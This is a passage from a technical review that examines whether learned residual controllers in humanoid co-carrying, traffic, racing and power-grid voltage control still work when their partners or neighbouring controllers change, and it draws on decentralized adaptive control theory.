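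Carrying is a harder test than close flight, because each carrier feels the other's pushes and pulls through the object and responds to them.

In *COLA*, Du, Li and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to help a person carry boxes, stretchers and carts. The deployed policy receives only the robot's own joint positions and velocities, its orientation and its previous commands, over the last 25 steps. It can respond to the partner without a force sensor or any measurement of the object, because a joint under load stops short of its target position by an amount that depends on the force.

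In training, a residual teacher that had access to the object's true motion first learned to correct a nominal whole-body controller. The deployed policy then learned to imitate the combined behavior of the controller and the residual. Since the policy is a single network, nobody can mistakenly retune the controller and leave the residual unchanged, but whatever the teacher learned about the controller is now spread through the network's weights.

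That partner was a simulated body attached to the far end of the object. The simulator gave it random speeds, turning rates and heights, using a proportional-derivative (PD) controller for turning and height. A PD controller's output depends on the current error and how fast it is changing. Du and colleagues varied the targets but describe no variation in the controller's gains.

Some of the resulting behavior looks like an expectation about the partner. When Du and colleagues slowly increased a simulated pull on the robot's hands, it adjusted its balance and stayed in place until the pull exceeded 15 newtons, then began to follow. It braced against a sustained push on the torso but followed a smaller pull on the hand. This behavior suits a human partner, who pulls harder without thinking when the robot does not move. A second robot that limited its pull to 10 newtons might never get the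 first to follow. The researchers did not test this case, but it shows how a policy that never measures force could still encode the force its partner usually applies.

Du and colleagues' tests of memory length are consistent with the earlier point that outdated data slow adaptation. Lengthening the history from 25 to 50 steps slightly worsened speed tracking. The interaction force stayed the same when the robot followed its partner, but rose by about 10 percent when the robot led. A Transformer, an architecture that handles long sequences, did much worse. They suggest that when both carriers start to move from rest, the older observations bias the robot toward standing still, so it hesitates.

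The size of the benefit is unclear because the abstract gives a 24.7 percent reduction in human effort, while the introduction gives 31.47 percent. Both figures refer to simulation, where "effort" is the average horizontal force between the support body and the object.

| Version | Average force |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 19.4 N |
| Explicit estimate of the partner's goal | 19.1 N |
| *COLA*, following | 14.6 N |
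| *COLA*, leading, with a velocity command | 12.3 N |

The published results support the lower figure in the abstract. The follower's force is 24.8 percent below the Transformer's, which matches that figure apart from rounding. No pair of values in the full results gives 31.47 percent. That figure would fit the leading version if the method it was compared with had needed 17.9 newtons. It may come from a comparison with a plain network trained end to end, which the text discusses but whose row is missing from the results.

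Du and colleagues also ran the policy on real hardware, with human partners in place of the simulated support body. Twenty-three people who watched recorded videos, but did not carry anything themselves, rated its smoothness and height tracking at 3.96 out of 5, against 3.09 for the plain network. Nobody compared one partner's settings with another's.

### A partner that lifts more or less than in training

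*COACT* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the partner. The humanoid starts without touching the object, lifts it with a partner, carries it, puts it down and lets go. The reference motions come from 50 recordings of two people carrying boxes, buckets, desks and chairs. The policy receives the state of the robot's joints and body, the measured position and orientation of the object, and the current frame of the reference motion, including whether the robot's hands should be touching the object. It receives no measurement of the partner's force.

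The simulated partner is a force on one point of the object. Leaving out some limits on its size and rate, the rule is

$$F = m\left(\omega^2\, \Delta p + 2\omega\, \Delta v\right) + \alpha\, m g$$

where $m$ is the object's mass and $g$ is gravity. $\Delta p$ and $\Delta v$ measure how far the partner's end of the object is from its planned position and velocity. The number $\omega$ sets how stiffly the partner corrects such errors, and $\alpha$ is the share of the weight that it lifts in any case. With a 5 kg object and $\alpha = 0.5$, the partner lifts with 24.5 newtons. If its end sinks 5 cm too low, it adds 5 × 16 × 0.05 = 4 newtons, because $\omega$ was always 4. In training, $\alpha$ took a new random value between 0.4 and 0.6 for each attempt.

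Xia and colleagues then froze the policy and varied $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.8. The success rate stayed within ten percentage points of its peak. Under the usual conditions, the success rate on the training motions was 84 percent. The humanoid's share of the vertical force fell steadily as the partner lifted more, from about half to between 30 and 38 percent.

Of these experiments, this sweep comes closest to a swap test, and it is evidence against the view that learned corrections are fragile. The policy had no adaptation module and no measurement of the partner's force, and it was trained only within the range 0.4 to 0.6. It still worked with partners that lifted far less or far more than any in training.

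This kind of change is relatively easy to tolerate, though, because the share $\alpha$ only adds a constant upward push, which cannot by itself make a linear control loop unstable. A change in $\omega$, or a delay in the partner's response, would change how the object reacts when the humanoid moves it. Xia and colleagues held $\omega$ fixed in training and do not report testing a range of values.

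The partner's own position correction must also have offset much of the change in its fixed share. If the humanoid had carried only what that share left over, its part would have fallen from 80 to 20 percent, but it fell only from about 50 percent to the thirties.

At $\alpha = 0.2$, for example, the fixed share supports 20 percent of the weight and the humanoid supports about 50 percent, leaving about 30 percent for the correction. By the formula, the partner's end of the object must hang 0.3 × 9.8/16 = 0.18 meters below its planned height to produce that force. This estimate is rough because the reported averages also cover lifting and placing. It can't hold for objects above about 5 kg, because the correction is limited to 15 newtons.

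A trial in which the object sagged like this could still have counted as a success, because the criterion required only an average lift of more than half the planned height, a final position within 10 cm of the target, and a stable placement and release. A sweep that measured the sag or the joint torques might have shown a larger effect than the success rate did.

The partner's timing also made the task easier, because the recorded motion that the policy follows determines when the partner starts and stops helping, which keeps the two synchronized. When Xia and colleagues trained a version whose partner also pushed outside the recorded contact phases, the success rate fell from 84 to 76 percent. That version had trained with the badly timed partner, so the drop reflects a harder task. The experiment did not test what happens when a familiar partner suddenly starts late.

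Another of their comparisons could be mistaken for a swap test. They trained policies with different partners, or with none, and measured success on the recorded motions and on a harder set in which the object started up to 20 cm and 45 degrees from its usual place.

| Partner | Success, recorded motions | Success, shifted starts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 6.0% |
| Adapted from *COLA* | 73.5% | 37.3% |
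| Adapted from *PAINT* | 73.9% | 28.5% |
| *COACT*'s own | 83.9% | 46.8% |

The top row measures how hard it is to learn and do the job alone, because that policy had no partner in training or testing. It does not show what happens when a neighbor is switched off. A swap test would take the policy in the bottom row and remove its partner, but Xia and colleagues report no such run.

The paper does not specify whether the policies in the two middle rows were tested with the partners they had trained with or with *COACT*'s partner. If each was tested with its own partner, the rows compare training methods and involve no swap. If all were tested with *COACT*'s partner, the middle rows are swap tests, with success 10 to 18 points below that of the policy tested with a familiar partner. Even then, the gap would reflect both the swap and the quality of the training.

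### People in place of the simulated partner

Xia and colleagues ran the same policy on a real humanoid with three human partners, although the policy had previously lifted only with a partner modeled by a simple formula. The robot completed the whole sequence in 92 of 120 trials (77 percent), with success rates from 70 to 83 percent across seven objects.

The rate is seven points lower than in simulation, but with 120 trials, chance could explain a difference of about that size. The real trials also used only 12 of the 50 motions. Even a reliable drop could have several causes, such as friction, sensor noise or the partner, and no trial ran the simulated partner's rule on real hardware for comparison.

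A person is also an unusually accommodating replacement. Each of the three people performed the partner's side of the recorded motion that the robot was following, so they knew the plan. They could also lift more if the robot lifted too little. Xia and colleagues break down the results by object and motion but not by person, and they don't report measurements of how hard each person worked. The trials show how well the robot and person did together, and the people may have done some of the adapting.

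Yang and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, measured the human side directly. Their wheeled robot arm has a force sensor at the gripper. A learned model predicts how the object will move next, and a separate rule adds a velocity that depends on the measured push:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + M^{-1}(w_t - D v_t)\,\Delta t$$

Here $w_t$ is the filtered force and torque at the gripper, $M$ and $D$ are a virtual mass and damping, and $\Delta t$ is the time step. When the person stops pushing, this velocity decays to zero. In 108 trials with six users, the full system reduced the mechanical work exchanged between person and robot by 59 percent compared with the push rule alone and by 20 percent compared with a hand-designed planner combined with the same rule.

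In this design, the response to the partner's push is a short formula that an engineer can inspect and retune. The prediction still contains assumptions about partners, because it comes from recordings of 31 pairs of people carrying a 27 kg stretcher. In the trials, one of the carriers was a robot and the load was a 3.75 kg box. Encouragingly, the benefit persisted despite both changes. As with the humanoids, though, the six users were free to adjust to the robot, and Yang and Mavrogiannis did not vary the partner in a controlled way.

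None of these carrying experiments swapped one automatic teammate for another, and the robots in *PAINT*'s teams all run copies of a single policy. Success with people may not transfer to machines, because a person gives way when the object pulls in an unexpected direction. *COACT*'s simulated partner also gives way, since its corrective force never exceeds 15 newtons.

If an engineer made the partner stiffer by doubling its $\omega$ from 4 to 8, its correction for a 5 cm error on a 5 kg object would rise from 4 to 16 newtons and reach the force limit. Without the limit, a 20 cm disagreement would produce 64 newtons, more than the object's weight. The humanoid would then have to work against its partner as well as the load, and it never trained against partner forces that strong.

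## What do learned corrections assume about their neighbors in traffic and power grids?

On roads and power grids, a controller usually has many neighbors, most of them run by other companies or agencies. Researchers who train learned corrections for these settings tend to simulate the neighbors with one fixed rule, play back recordings of them or leave them out. In two cases, they tested the trained correction beside neighbors that behaved differently from those in training. A car-following controller still performed well, but a racing controller crashed more often, although its lap times improved.

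### Following another car

Long, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Physics Enhanced Residual Policy Learning (PERPL) for safety cruising*, trained a residual policy for automated cars that share a lane with human drivers. The nominal controller aims to stay 2 seconds behind the car ahead, plus 4 meters. It sets the acceleration in proportion to the position error $\Delta d$ and the speed difference $\Delta v$, and the residual $a_{\text{RL}}$ comes on top:

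$$a = B(K_d\,\Delta d + K_v\,\Delta v + a_{\text{RL}})$$

$B$ is a safety barrier that changes the command only if the gap would otherwise leave the range of 1 to 3 seconds. Messages from other cars arrive 0.3 seconds late, and the simulated car also takes time to respond to its own commands.

In training, the car ahead replayed the recorded motion of a real car, so it affected the car behind but could not react to it. This one-way coupling is a fair approximation of ordinary driving, because drivers mostly respond to what is in front of them. It also means that a different leader can disturb the follower but cannot make its control loop unstable. The residual can still become tuned to the kinds of speed changes in the recordings, where acceleration and braking stayed within 3 m/s².

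Long and colleagues then tested the controllers behind new leaders, including some whose recordings they had edited to add harsher acceleration and braking. The table gives the typical error in the time gap.

| Controller | Training leaders | New leaders, same range | Harsher leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal controller alone | 0.33 s | 0.37 s | 1.73 s |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.17 s | 0.17 s | 2.43 s |
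| Nominal controller with residual | 0.10 s | 0.15 s | 0.42 s |

Behind the harsher leaders, the residual controller's error almost tripled but was still a quarter of the nominal controller's. The policy without a nominal controller did worst, and the safety barrier intervened 8 percent of the time. In one run, that policy braked too gently behind a slowing leader until the barrier forced a deceleration of 12.1 m/s², harder than an ordinary car can brake. A sound nominal controller seems to limit the damage when a neighbor behaves outside the range seen in training, at least if the neighbor doesn't react.

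The researchers also simulated a line of ten cars. The first followed a recording from a congested highway, three were automated, and the other six followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that computes a driver's acceleration from speed, gap and speed difference. All six had the same settings, including a preferred time gap of 1.2 seconds. The residual cut the typical gap error from 0.44 to 0.20 seconds and led to a 9 percent drop in the measure of how strongly speed changes pass down the line. In a longer line, they varied the share of automated cars, but they describe no test with different driver settings.

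New car-following software in the other vehicles could upset the timing of such a correction. Each automated car can receive data from up to three cars ahead, and one of the three automated cars had three simulated drivers in front of it. Suppose the first of those drivers slows gently from 10 m/s. According to the driver formula, the slowdown takes about 1.4 seconds to pass from one car to the next, so it reaches the car directly ahead of the automated one after 2.8 seconds. A residual that uses this data could learn to brake with that delay. If an update shortened the drivers' preferred time gap to 0.8 seconds, the slowdown would arrive after 1.9 seconds, and the learned braking would come almost a second late. This is an inference from the formula, not a test result. The nominal controller would still react to the car directly ahead, which should prevent the worst outcomes.

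*Online Adaptive Platoon Control for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from an overlapping team, describes a controller that adapts while it runs. It commands all the cars centrally, so they are not neighbors in the sense used here. In simulation, the residual network learned to correct errors in how the cars carried out commands. One such error turned a command $u$ into $1.1u - 3$ plus random noise. The network retrained every 2 seconds, and the accumulated position error over four tests was on average 58.5 percent lower than with the physical model alone. On three small robot cars, the reported reduction was 73 percent.

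In one of the four simulated tests, the largest speed error was 1.7 m/s with the residual and 0.9 m/s without it, because the network had too little data at the start. A separately run car with new software might cause similarly bad corrections until the network adapts, though Zhang, Huang and colleagues did not test this.

### When the car's own actions come back to it

On a circular road, a car affects the drivers behind it, and that effect eventually travels around the ring and reaches the car from the front. Sheng, Huang and Chen (2024), in *Traffic expertise meets residual RL*, simulated 22 cars on a ring 220 to 270 meters long, where small speed changes grow into stop-and-go waves. One car was automated, and a residual policy corrected its conventional wave-smoothing controller. The other 21 followed the Intelligent Driver Model with typical highway settings and a little random noise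 in their acceleration.

The average speed on the ring was 4.0 m/s with this method, compared with 3.2 to 3.4 m/s with three learning methods without a nominal controller. Sheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5 and 11 cars, but they appear to have trained a new policy each time. The results therefore show that the method can learn beside different numbers of cars, but not how a frozen policy would perform if the traffic changed.

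The method also uses the driver formula in a learned model of traffic, where the policy practices to save time in the simulator. This model starts from the Intelligent Driver Model and adds its own correction. The starting point is almost right because the simulated drivers obey the same formula. Both the learned model and the policy would be less accurate with real drivers or cars running another company's software.

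With two-way coupling, the consequences could be worse than a late reaction. The automated car smooths traffic by leaving a gap in which an approaching wave can die out, and the right size and timing of that gap depend on how the other 21 drivers respond. If a software update made them brake more sharply, the waves could return sooner than the policy is tuned for. If it made them drive more smoothly, the policy might hold the car back for waves that no longer form, and the only symptom would be a slightly lower average speed. Both outcomes are inferences.

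Newer adaptive controllers still train beside neighbors that follow simple rules. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), for example, puts one simulated driver, who follows a classical car-following formula, between a recorded lead car and the learner.

### Overtaking faster opponents

The closest thing to a swap test in traffic comes from simulated racing. In *RaceMOP* (Trumpp, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024), the nominal planner of a one-tenth-scale race car steers toward an open gap and treats walls and other cars as points that repel the car. A residual policy corrects the steering and speed using laser scans from the last 0.36 seconds, without a map or direct information about the opponents' plans.

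The opponents in training followed a precomputed racing line at 70, 75 or 80 percent of its full speed. They never reacted to the learner by blocking it or making room. With opponents at 75 percent, the residual reduced the crash rate from 23.6 to 0.33 percent of overtaking attempts and the average lap time from 57.4 to 52.4 seconds. On four tracks not used in training, the crash rate was 0.42 percent.

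Trumpp and colleagues then raised the opponents' speed to 85 percent, just outside the training range, without retraining the policy. The crash rate rose from about one in 300 attempts to one in 116 (0.86 percent). They explain that the car sometimes tried to pass with too small a speed advantage, and the opponent cut the corner before the pass was complete. The policy had in effect learned how long it takes to pass the slower cars.

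Meanwhile, the average lap time improved to 52.0 seconds because the car lost less time behind faster opponents before it could overtake. A team that looked only at lap times would have thought the change harmless or even helpful.

The increase in crashes is uncertain because the standard deviation across five training runs was 0.62 percentage points. Trumpp and colleagues call the increase marginal, and the policy still crashed far less often than the nominal planner had against slower opponents. But a different speed is only a mild change in an opponent's behavior. If new software made an opponent move across when a car drew alongside, the gap could close halfway through a pass. The policy never trained against an opponent that does this, and Trumpp and colleagues name more varied opponents as future work.

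### Signals at neighboring intersections

A traffic signal is a neighbor of the cars that approach it. Jayawardana, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-residual Mixture of Experts Learning for Cooperative Control in Multi-vehicle Systems*, trained automated cars to save fuel as they pass through signalized intersections. Their residual receives the car's state $s$ and a description $c$ of the traffic scenario, including features such as lane length and road slope. A second network sets the weight $g_k$ of each of several nominal controllers $\pi_k$:

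$$a = \sum_k g_k(s, c)\,\pi_k(s) + f_\theta(s, c)$$

In simulations based on three US cities, emissions were 4 to 9 percent lower than with the best competing method. Jayawardana and colleagues found that one common nominal controller works well in light traffic and needs a large correction in congestion, so a single fixed residual would be a poor fit. The scenario description should also help if a city retimes a signal, provided that the description includes the timing, though this too is an inference. Without the timing, the car might slow down to meet a green light that now comes at a different time.

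Traffic signals are also neighbors of each other, because the timing of each one affects when a group of cars reaches the next. *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation* (Turnau, Da and colleagues, 2025) corrects the training simulator rather than the deployed command. When the policy selects a signal's action in the simulator, a forward model predicts the result of that action on the real road. An inverse model then estimates which action would produce the same result in the simulator, and the simulator executes that one instead. The policy therefore trains on more realistic consequences. After training, it runs without the correction.

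In the method's basic form, each intersection's two models use only local information. Turnau and colleagues add the traffic counts and chosen actions of nearby intersections:

$$\hat{o}_i = f_i(o_i^L, a_i^L), \qquad \hat{a}_i = h_i(o_i^L, a_i^L, \hat{o}_i)$$

The superscript $L$ marks information from both intersection $i$ and its neighbors, $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted next observation, and $\hat{a}_i$ is the substitute action. The "real road" was a second simulator in which cars accelerated and braked more gently, as they would in rain or snow. The table shows average travel times in seconds for a row of three intersections and a grid of sixteen.

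| Training | 3, rain | 16, rain | 3, snow | 16, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 309.9 | 485.6 | 473.3 | 593.1 |
| Correction from local information | 276.9 | 476.7 | 463.4 | 573.1 |
| Correction with neighbors' information | 263.0 | 467.1 | 456.1 | 566.2 |

Information about the neighbors shortened trips by a further 1 to 5 percent. The corrected policies look slightly better than they are, because Turnau and colleagues chose the best stage of each training run by its travel time in the second simulator.

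They also removed the neighbors' information piece by piece for the three intersections in rain. Without the neighbors' actions in the forward model, the average trip took 303 seconds. When they left either the counts or the actions out of the inverse model, the correction gave no benefit. Each figure comes from only two runs. These results are worse than the 277 seconds for the version with no neighbor information in either model, so the missing data can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the two models work poorly together when only one takes the neighbors into account.

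The finding most relevant to learned corrections in general is what Turnau and colleagues call the "cascading invalidation effect". An intersection computes its substitute action on the assumption that its neighbors will carry out the actions they chose. If a neighbor replaces its own action at the same moment, that assumption is false, and both corrections may be wrong. The remedy is to correct only some intersections at a time, in a fixed alternating pattern or at random.

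In tests with different correction probabilities, the average trip took 261 seconds when each of the three intersections corrected its action 20 percent of the time. At 80 percent it took 298 seconds, which wiped out most of the benefit. Any two neighbors both correct their actions in 4 percent of steps in the first case and 64 percent in the second. More correction should make the simulator more realistic, so conflict between neighbors is a likely cause of the longer trips. The version that ignores neighbors makes no assumption about them that could be violated, and it did better than the 80 percent setting even though, as described, it corrects every action.

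Suppose a city puts the middle of the three signals on a fixed timetable after training. The forward models may remain fairly accurate, because they take the neighbor's actual action as an input. But the deployed policies observe only the traffic at their own intersections. Their weights reflect the arrival patterns that the old middle signal produced, so the policies might give a green light to an empty road shortly before a group of cars arrives on another. Retraining with the old road data might not fully fix this, because the new timetable could create combinations of signals and queues missing from that data. Turnau and colleagues did not test this kind of replacement.

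### Voltage control without neighbors

In the power-grid example, the residual has no neighboring controllers to learn from. *Residual Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) starts from an optimizer that calculates how much reactive power each device should supply to keep voltages within limits and waste as little power as possible. The optimizer needs a model of the power lines, but utilities rarely have an exact one, so the residual corrects for the resulting errors. In the simulations, the model overstated the lines' resistance and reactance by 50 percent on two test networks and by 30 percent on a third.

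Its performance was good. Liu and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of an optimizer with a perfect model. The residual cut this shortfall by 44, 50 and 75 percent on the three networks, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. A second, smaller residual trained on top of the first raised the reduction to about 80 percent on all three. (The text says the shortfall fell "to" these figures, but its breakdown of the first set of gains shows that it fell by them.)

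One central policy controls all the inverters and similar devices on each network, from four on the smallest to ten on the largest. Liu and colleagues describe no other equipment that regulates voltage, so there were no neighbor settings to hold fixed or vary. They tested the policy in the same environment where it had trained.

Real networks have other regulators. *Two-Stage Active Distribution Network Voltage Control via LLM-RL Collaboration* (2026) argues that operators must use inverters together with capacitors and tap-changing transformers, which adjust the voltage in steps. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) optimizes inverters, capacitors, tap-changing transformers and batteries together. Its transformers have 32 steps over a range of plus or minus 10 percent, so each step shifts the voltage by about 0.6 percent. Modeling these devices is an improvement,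 but when one operator controls them all, none of them represents a neighbor whose owner could change its settings independently.

Suppose a utility trained the residual on a line that also has a privately owned solar farm. One unit of reactive power from the utility's inverter would raise the local voltage by 1 percent if nothing else reacted. The farm's inverters absorb half a unit for every 1 percent rise, so the voltage rises by only 0.67 percent. The residual and optimizer together learn to supply 1.5 units to raise the voltage by 1 percent.

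If the farm's owner then switches its inverters to a constant output, the same 1.5 units raise the voltage by 1.5 percent. The policy receives the voltage and reactive power at every point on the network, so it would observe the farm's current output but not that the farm had stopped reacting. The result might be hard to notice, because Liu and colleagues' penalty counts only voltages outside the limits. If the voltage stayed within them, the main symptom could be somewhat higher line losses. The residual can shift each device by up to half of its reactive-power limit, which is enough to allow an error of this size.

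Slower neighbors, such as tap changers, would create a different problem. Liu and colleagues assume that a command affects only the present step, and train the policy to maximize the immediate reward. This makes sense for fast inverters on their own. But a tap changer typically moves only after a voltage deviation has lasted for some time, so the inverters' commands now can affect its position a minute later. Training on immediate rewards would not teach the policy to account for that effect. If the utility shortened the delay, the tap changer might start responding to deviations that the inverters were about to remove.

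### Outside the simulator

The main results for car following, racing, signals and voltage control come from simulations, so they include no real incidents in which retuning a neighboring controller disrupted a learned correction. Other learned traffic controllers have run on real roads. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) covers controllers that set speed limits, and *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a controller for a stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville. Both papers are about learned traffic control in general, so they provide only indirect evidence about residual policies.

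Jayawardana and colleagues mention a highway experiment with a hundred automated vehicles and observe that real deployments typically use strategies tailored to one fixed setting, such as a particular stretch of road. Tailoring makes a deployment easier to get right at first, but there is then little reason to expect a learned correction to work with any traffic other than what that road had at the time.

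The two grid incidents described earlier, on Kauai and at the solar facility, involved conventional controllers, and neither began when someone retuned a neighboring controller. At the solar facility, lowering one gain fixed the problem. A residual network has thousands of weights and no single gain to lower, unless its designers included an overall scale factor, as Jeon and colleagues did for their humanoid.

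## What happens when the neighbors adapt too?

Retuning a neighbor once gives an adaptive controller a new but fixed effective plant to learn. If the neighbor also adapts, each controller's corrections change the effective plant that the other is learning. Control engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s. They have proved that mutual adaptation can make a system unstable and that certain designs prevent this, but the proofs cover specific adaptive laws that differ substantially from neural adaptation modules.

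### Two controllers that work alone

In the earlier heater example, the neighbor settled within each of the learner's steps. Suppose instead that both controllers act at the same moment, and each adds $k$ times its own error to its heater setting. If the other heater stays constant, each step multiplies the error by $1 - k$, so either controller is stable alone with any gain below 2. When both act, the error factor depends on whether the rooms are off in the same direction or in opposite directions:

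$$\text{same direction: } 1 - 1.8k, \qquad \text{opposite directions: } 1 - 0.2k$$

With a gain of 1.5, each controller is stable when tested alone, because each step multiplies the error by −0.5. But if both controllers run together and both rooms start 1 degree too cold, each controller raises its heater by 1.5. Each room then warms by 1.5 degrees from its own heater and 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 degrees from its neighbor's, which leaves it 1.7 degrees too warm. After the next step both rooms are 2.9 degrees too cold, and the swings keep growing. With equal gains, the pair is stable only if the gain is below 2/1.8 = 1.11.

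The limit on one controller's gain also depends on the other's gain. If the neighbor's gain is 1.5, the learner's has to stay below 0.68. When both controllers use the same gain, the best value is 1, but this still leaves 80 percent of the error after each step, whereas a single controller with that gain removes all of the error in one step.

If the controllers take turns, a gain of 1.5 is stable on this plant, and the error eventually shrinks by about half each round. Turnau and colleagues use a similar remedy for neighboring traffic signals, letting only some of them correct their actions at each step.

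Adaptation adds a further problem because it makes each controller's gain depend on what its neighbor has just done. Suppose each controller estimates its effective gain by dividing the last change in its room's temperature by the last change in its own heater setting, then uses the inverse of that estimate as its gain.

If one room is too warm and the other too cold, the heaters move in opposite directions and mostly cancel each other out. Each controller estimates an effective gain of 0.2 and sets its own gain to 5, which removes the remaining error in one step. If a draft then cools both rooms by 1 degree, each controller adds 5 to its heater, and each room warms by 9 degrees, overshooting by 8. Both controllers now estimate an effective gain of 1.8, lower their gains to 0.56 and correct the overshoot in the next step.

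The building did not change between the two estimates, and each was correct for the data it came from. Using only one step of memory exaggerates the effect. A longer window would average over several disturbances, but the average would still depend on how often the neighbor had recently moved with or against the learner.

### Why weak coupling is not enough

Ioannou (1986) showed in *Decentralized adaptive control of interconnected systems* that a decentralized adaptive scheme, in which each controller adapts separately, can become unstable no matter how weak the interconnections are.

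A small example, which is not Ioannou's own, shows one way this can happen. Each heater now warms its own room gradually, but it also blows a little warm air straight onto the thermometer next door. With time in units of the room's own warming time,

$$\dot{x}_i = -x_i + u_i + d, \qquad y_i = x_i + \varepsilon u_j, \qquad u_i = -k_i v_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the room's temperature, $d$ is a steady draft, $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the coupling, and $y_i$ is the temperature at the thermometer. The reading $v_i$ follows $y_i$ with a lag of 0.1. Each controller raises its gain for as long as it measures an error:

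$$\dot{k}_i = \gamma v_i^2$$

Without coupling, each loop is stable at every positive gain, so a rising gain does no harm. With coupling and equal gains, the pair is stable only when $k$ is below $1.1/\varepsilon$. If one thermometer reads slightly high and the other slightly low, the first controller turns its heater down, which directly cools the second thermometer, and the second controller turns its heater up, which directly warms the first. When $\varepsilon k$ is large enough, each correction leads to a larger error.

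The steady draft keeps the error from reaching zero, so the gains keep rising toward the limit, which is 11 with a coupling of 0.1 and 110 with a coupling of 0.01. If the stronger coupling takes a day to cause instability, the weaker one takes nearly two years, because the gains rise more slowly as the error shrinks. An engineer would see the temperature control improve throughout that time.

In *Control Strategies for Complex Systems for Use in Aerospace Avionics*, Cruz, Kokotovic and Perkins (1983) describe the same danger in a single adaptive loop. They think the main risk arises when adaptation produces a high gain that interacts with fast dynamics missing from the designer's model. In the heater example, those missing dynamics are the neighbor's warm air.

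Slower adaptation does not always help. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, show that the parameters of a single loop can drift away even when they change extremely slowly. For one adjustable parameter and a periodic signal, their condition for stability is

$$\sum_n |\varphi_n|^2\, \mathrm{Re}\, H(j\omega_n) > 0$$

The term $|\varphi_n|^2$ is the signal's energy at frequency $\omega_n$, and the sign of $\mathrm{Re}\, H$ determines whether the plant's response at that frequency pushes the parameter in the right direction. For a plant with two equal lags, $H(s) = 1/(s+1)^2$, $\mathrm{Re}\, H$ is 0.48 at a frequency of 0.5 and −0.12 at a frequency of 2. If the signal contains only these two frequencies, the parameter drifts away when the fast one has more than four times the energy of the slow one.

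A neighbor that starts oscillating quickly could supply that energy, though this is an inference from the formula. Kokotovic and colleagues assume that the signal does not depend on the adapting parameter, and a neighbor that reacts to the learner would violate that assumption.

### Remedies and their conditions

A common remedy, the σ-modification, adds a leak that constantly pulls the parameter back. In the heater example, the rule could become

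$$\dot{k}_i = \gamma\,(v_i^2 - 0.01\,k_i)$$

With a coupling of 0.1 and a draft that would cool an unheated room by 1 degree, the gain settles at about 3.8, well below the limit of 11, but about a fifth of the draft's effect remains permanently. A draft about 4.3 times as strong would still push the gain to the limit.

Both features appear in the theory. Cruz and colleagues point out that with this kind of filtering or forgetting, some error remains even if the model matches the plant exactly. They define a region of starting conditions from which the system settles into a smaller set around the target. The designer tries to enlarge the region and shrink the set.

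Ioannou's modified controllers have a similar guarantee. The tracking and parameter errors converge exponentially to bounded sets if certain sufficient conditions hold and each subsystem has a relative degree of at most two. The relative degree is the number of integrations between a command and the measured output. It is one from heating power to temperature and two from force to position. A motor whose torque lags its command adds one more, so a position-controlled robot joint can easily exceed the limit of two. Without disturbances or coupling, the tracking errors go to zero.

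*Decentralized indirect adaptive control* (Praly and Trulsson, 1986) considers discrete-time controllers that each estimate a model of their own subsystem while ignoring the others. To keep adaptation stable, each estimator confines its estimates to a fixed region and scales its errors by the size of recent signals. The paper guarantees that every input and output stays bounded if the coupling and other unmodeled effects are small enough compared with those signals.

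Bounded signals can still have temporary bursts. Praly and Trulsson prove only that each controller's estimation error returns to a small value at least once in every so many steps, not that it stays small. They also warn against judging an estimator by its relative error before proving that the signals are bounded, because an adaptive controller might be able to make the relative error small only by letting the signals grow without limit.

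Other remedies also require limited coupling. *Stability analysis of decentralised robust adaptive control* uses dead zones, which stop adaptation when the error is small enough that the neighbors could have caused it. Its stability condition requires the interactions to be small relative to the stability of each loop. In *Decentralized Adaptive Control (1992)*, each controller scales its adaptation using its own input and the outputs of all the subsystems, and the stability conditions limit the unmodeled coupling.

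Adaptive controllers need no modification for some kinds of coupling. According to Praly and Trulsson, Gavel and Siljak proved in 1985 that ordinary adaptive controllers are globally stable if the coupling is the only unmodeled effect, acts where the commands act, and is accessible to the measured outputs. The heater example does not meet these conditions because the warm air reaches the thermometer without passing through the room. So Ioannou's result does not mean that all weakly coupled adaptive controllers will fail.

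### Sharing plans

A later line of research gives each controller some information about its neighbors' intended motion. In *Decentralized Control and Decentralized Adaptive Control*, Narendra (2006) presents work with Nicholas Oleng and Snehasis Mukhopadhyay in which every subsystem has a reference model, a simulated ideal version that generates its desired motion. Each controller knows all the desired motions but doesn't need to measure its neighbors' actual motion.

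For subsystems with one state variable each, and leaving out some constants, the command is

$$u_i = r_i + k_i x_i - \gamma_i (x_i - x_{mi}) - \sum_{j \neq i} \hat{l}_{ij}\, x_{mj}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reference input, $x_i$ is the actual state, and $x_{mi}$ is the desired state. The controller adapts $k_i$ and its estimate $\hat{l}_{ij}$ of how strongly neighbor $j$ affects it.

The disturbance from neighbor $j$ is $l_{ij} x_j$, which is the sum of a planned part, $l_{ij} x_{mj}$, and $l_{ij}$ times the neighbor's tracking error. The controller can learn to cancel the planned part because it has the neighbor's plan. The fixed feedback gain $\gamma_i$ must overcome the rest, which shrinks as the neighbor follows its plan more closely. If $\gamma_i$ is large enough, all the tracking errors go to zero, even though every controller adapts at once and none communicates during operation.

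The proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like number that combines all the subsystems' tracking and parameter errors and never increases. The proof requires an upper bound on the coupling, because $\gamma_i$ depends on it. For $N$ subsystems, Narendra's bound on $\gamma_i$ grows with $N - 1$. A later bound, from Patre and Joshi's *Decentralized Adaptive Control of Systems with Uncertain Interconnections, Plant-Model Mismatch and Actuator Failures*, grows with $(N - 1)^2$. The two bounds are equal for two subsystems, but for six the later one is five times as large, and the algebra of the proof supports the larger value.

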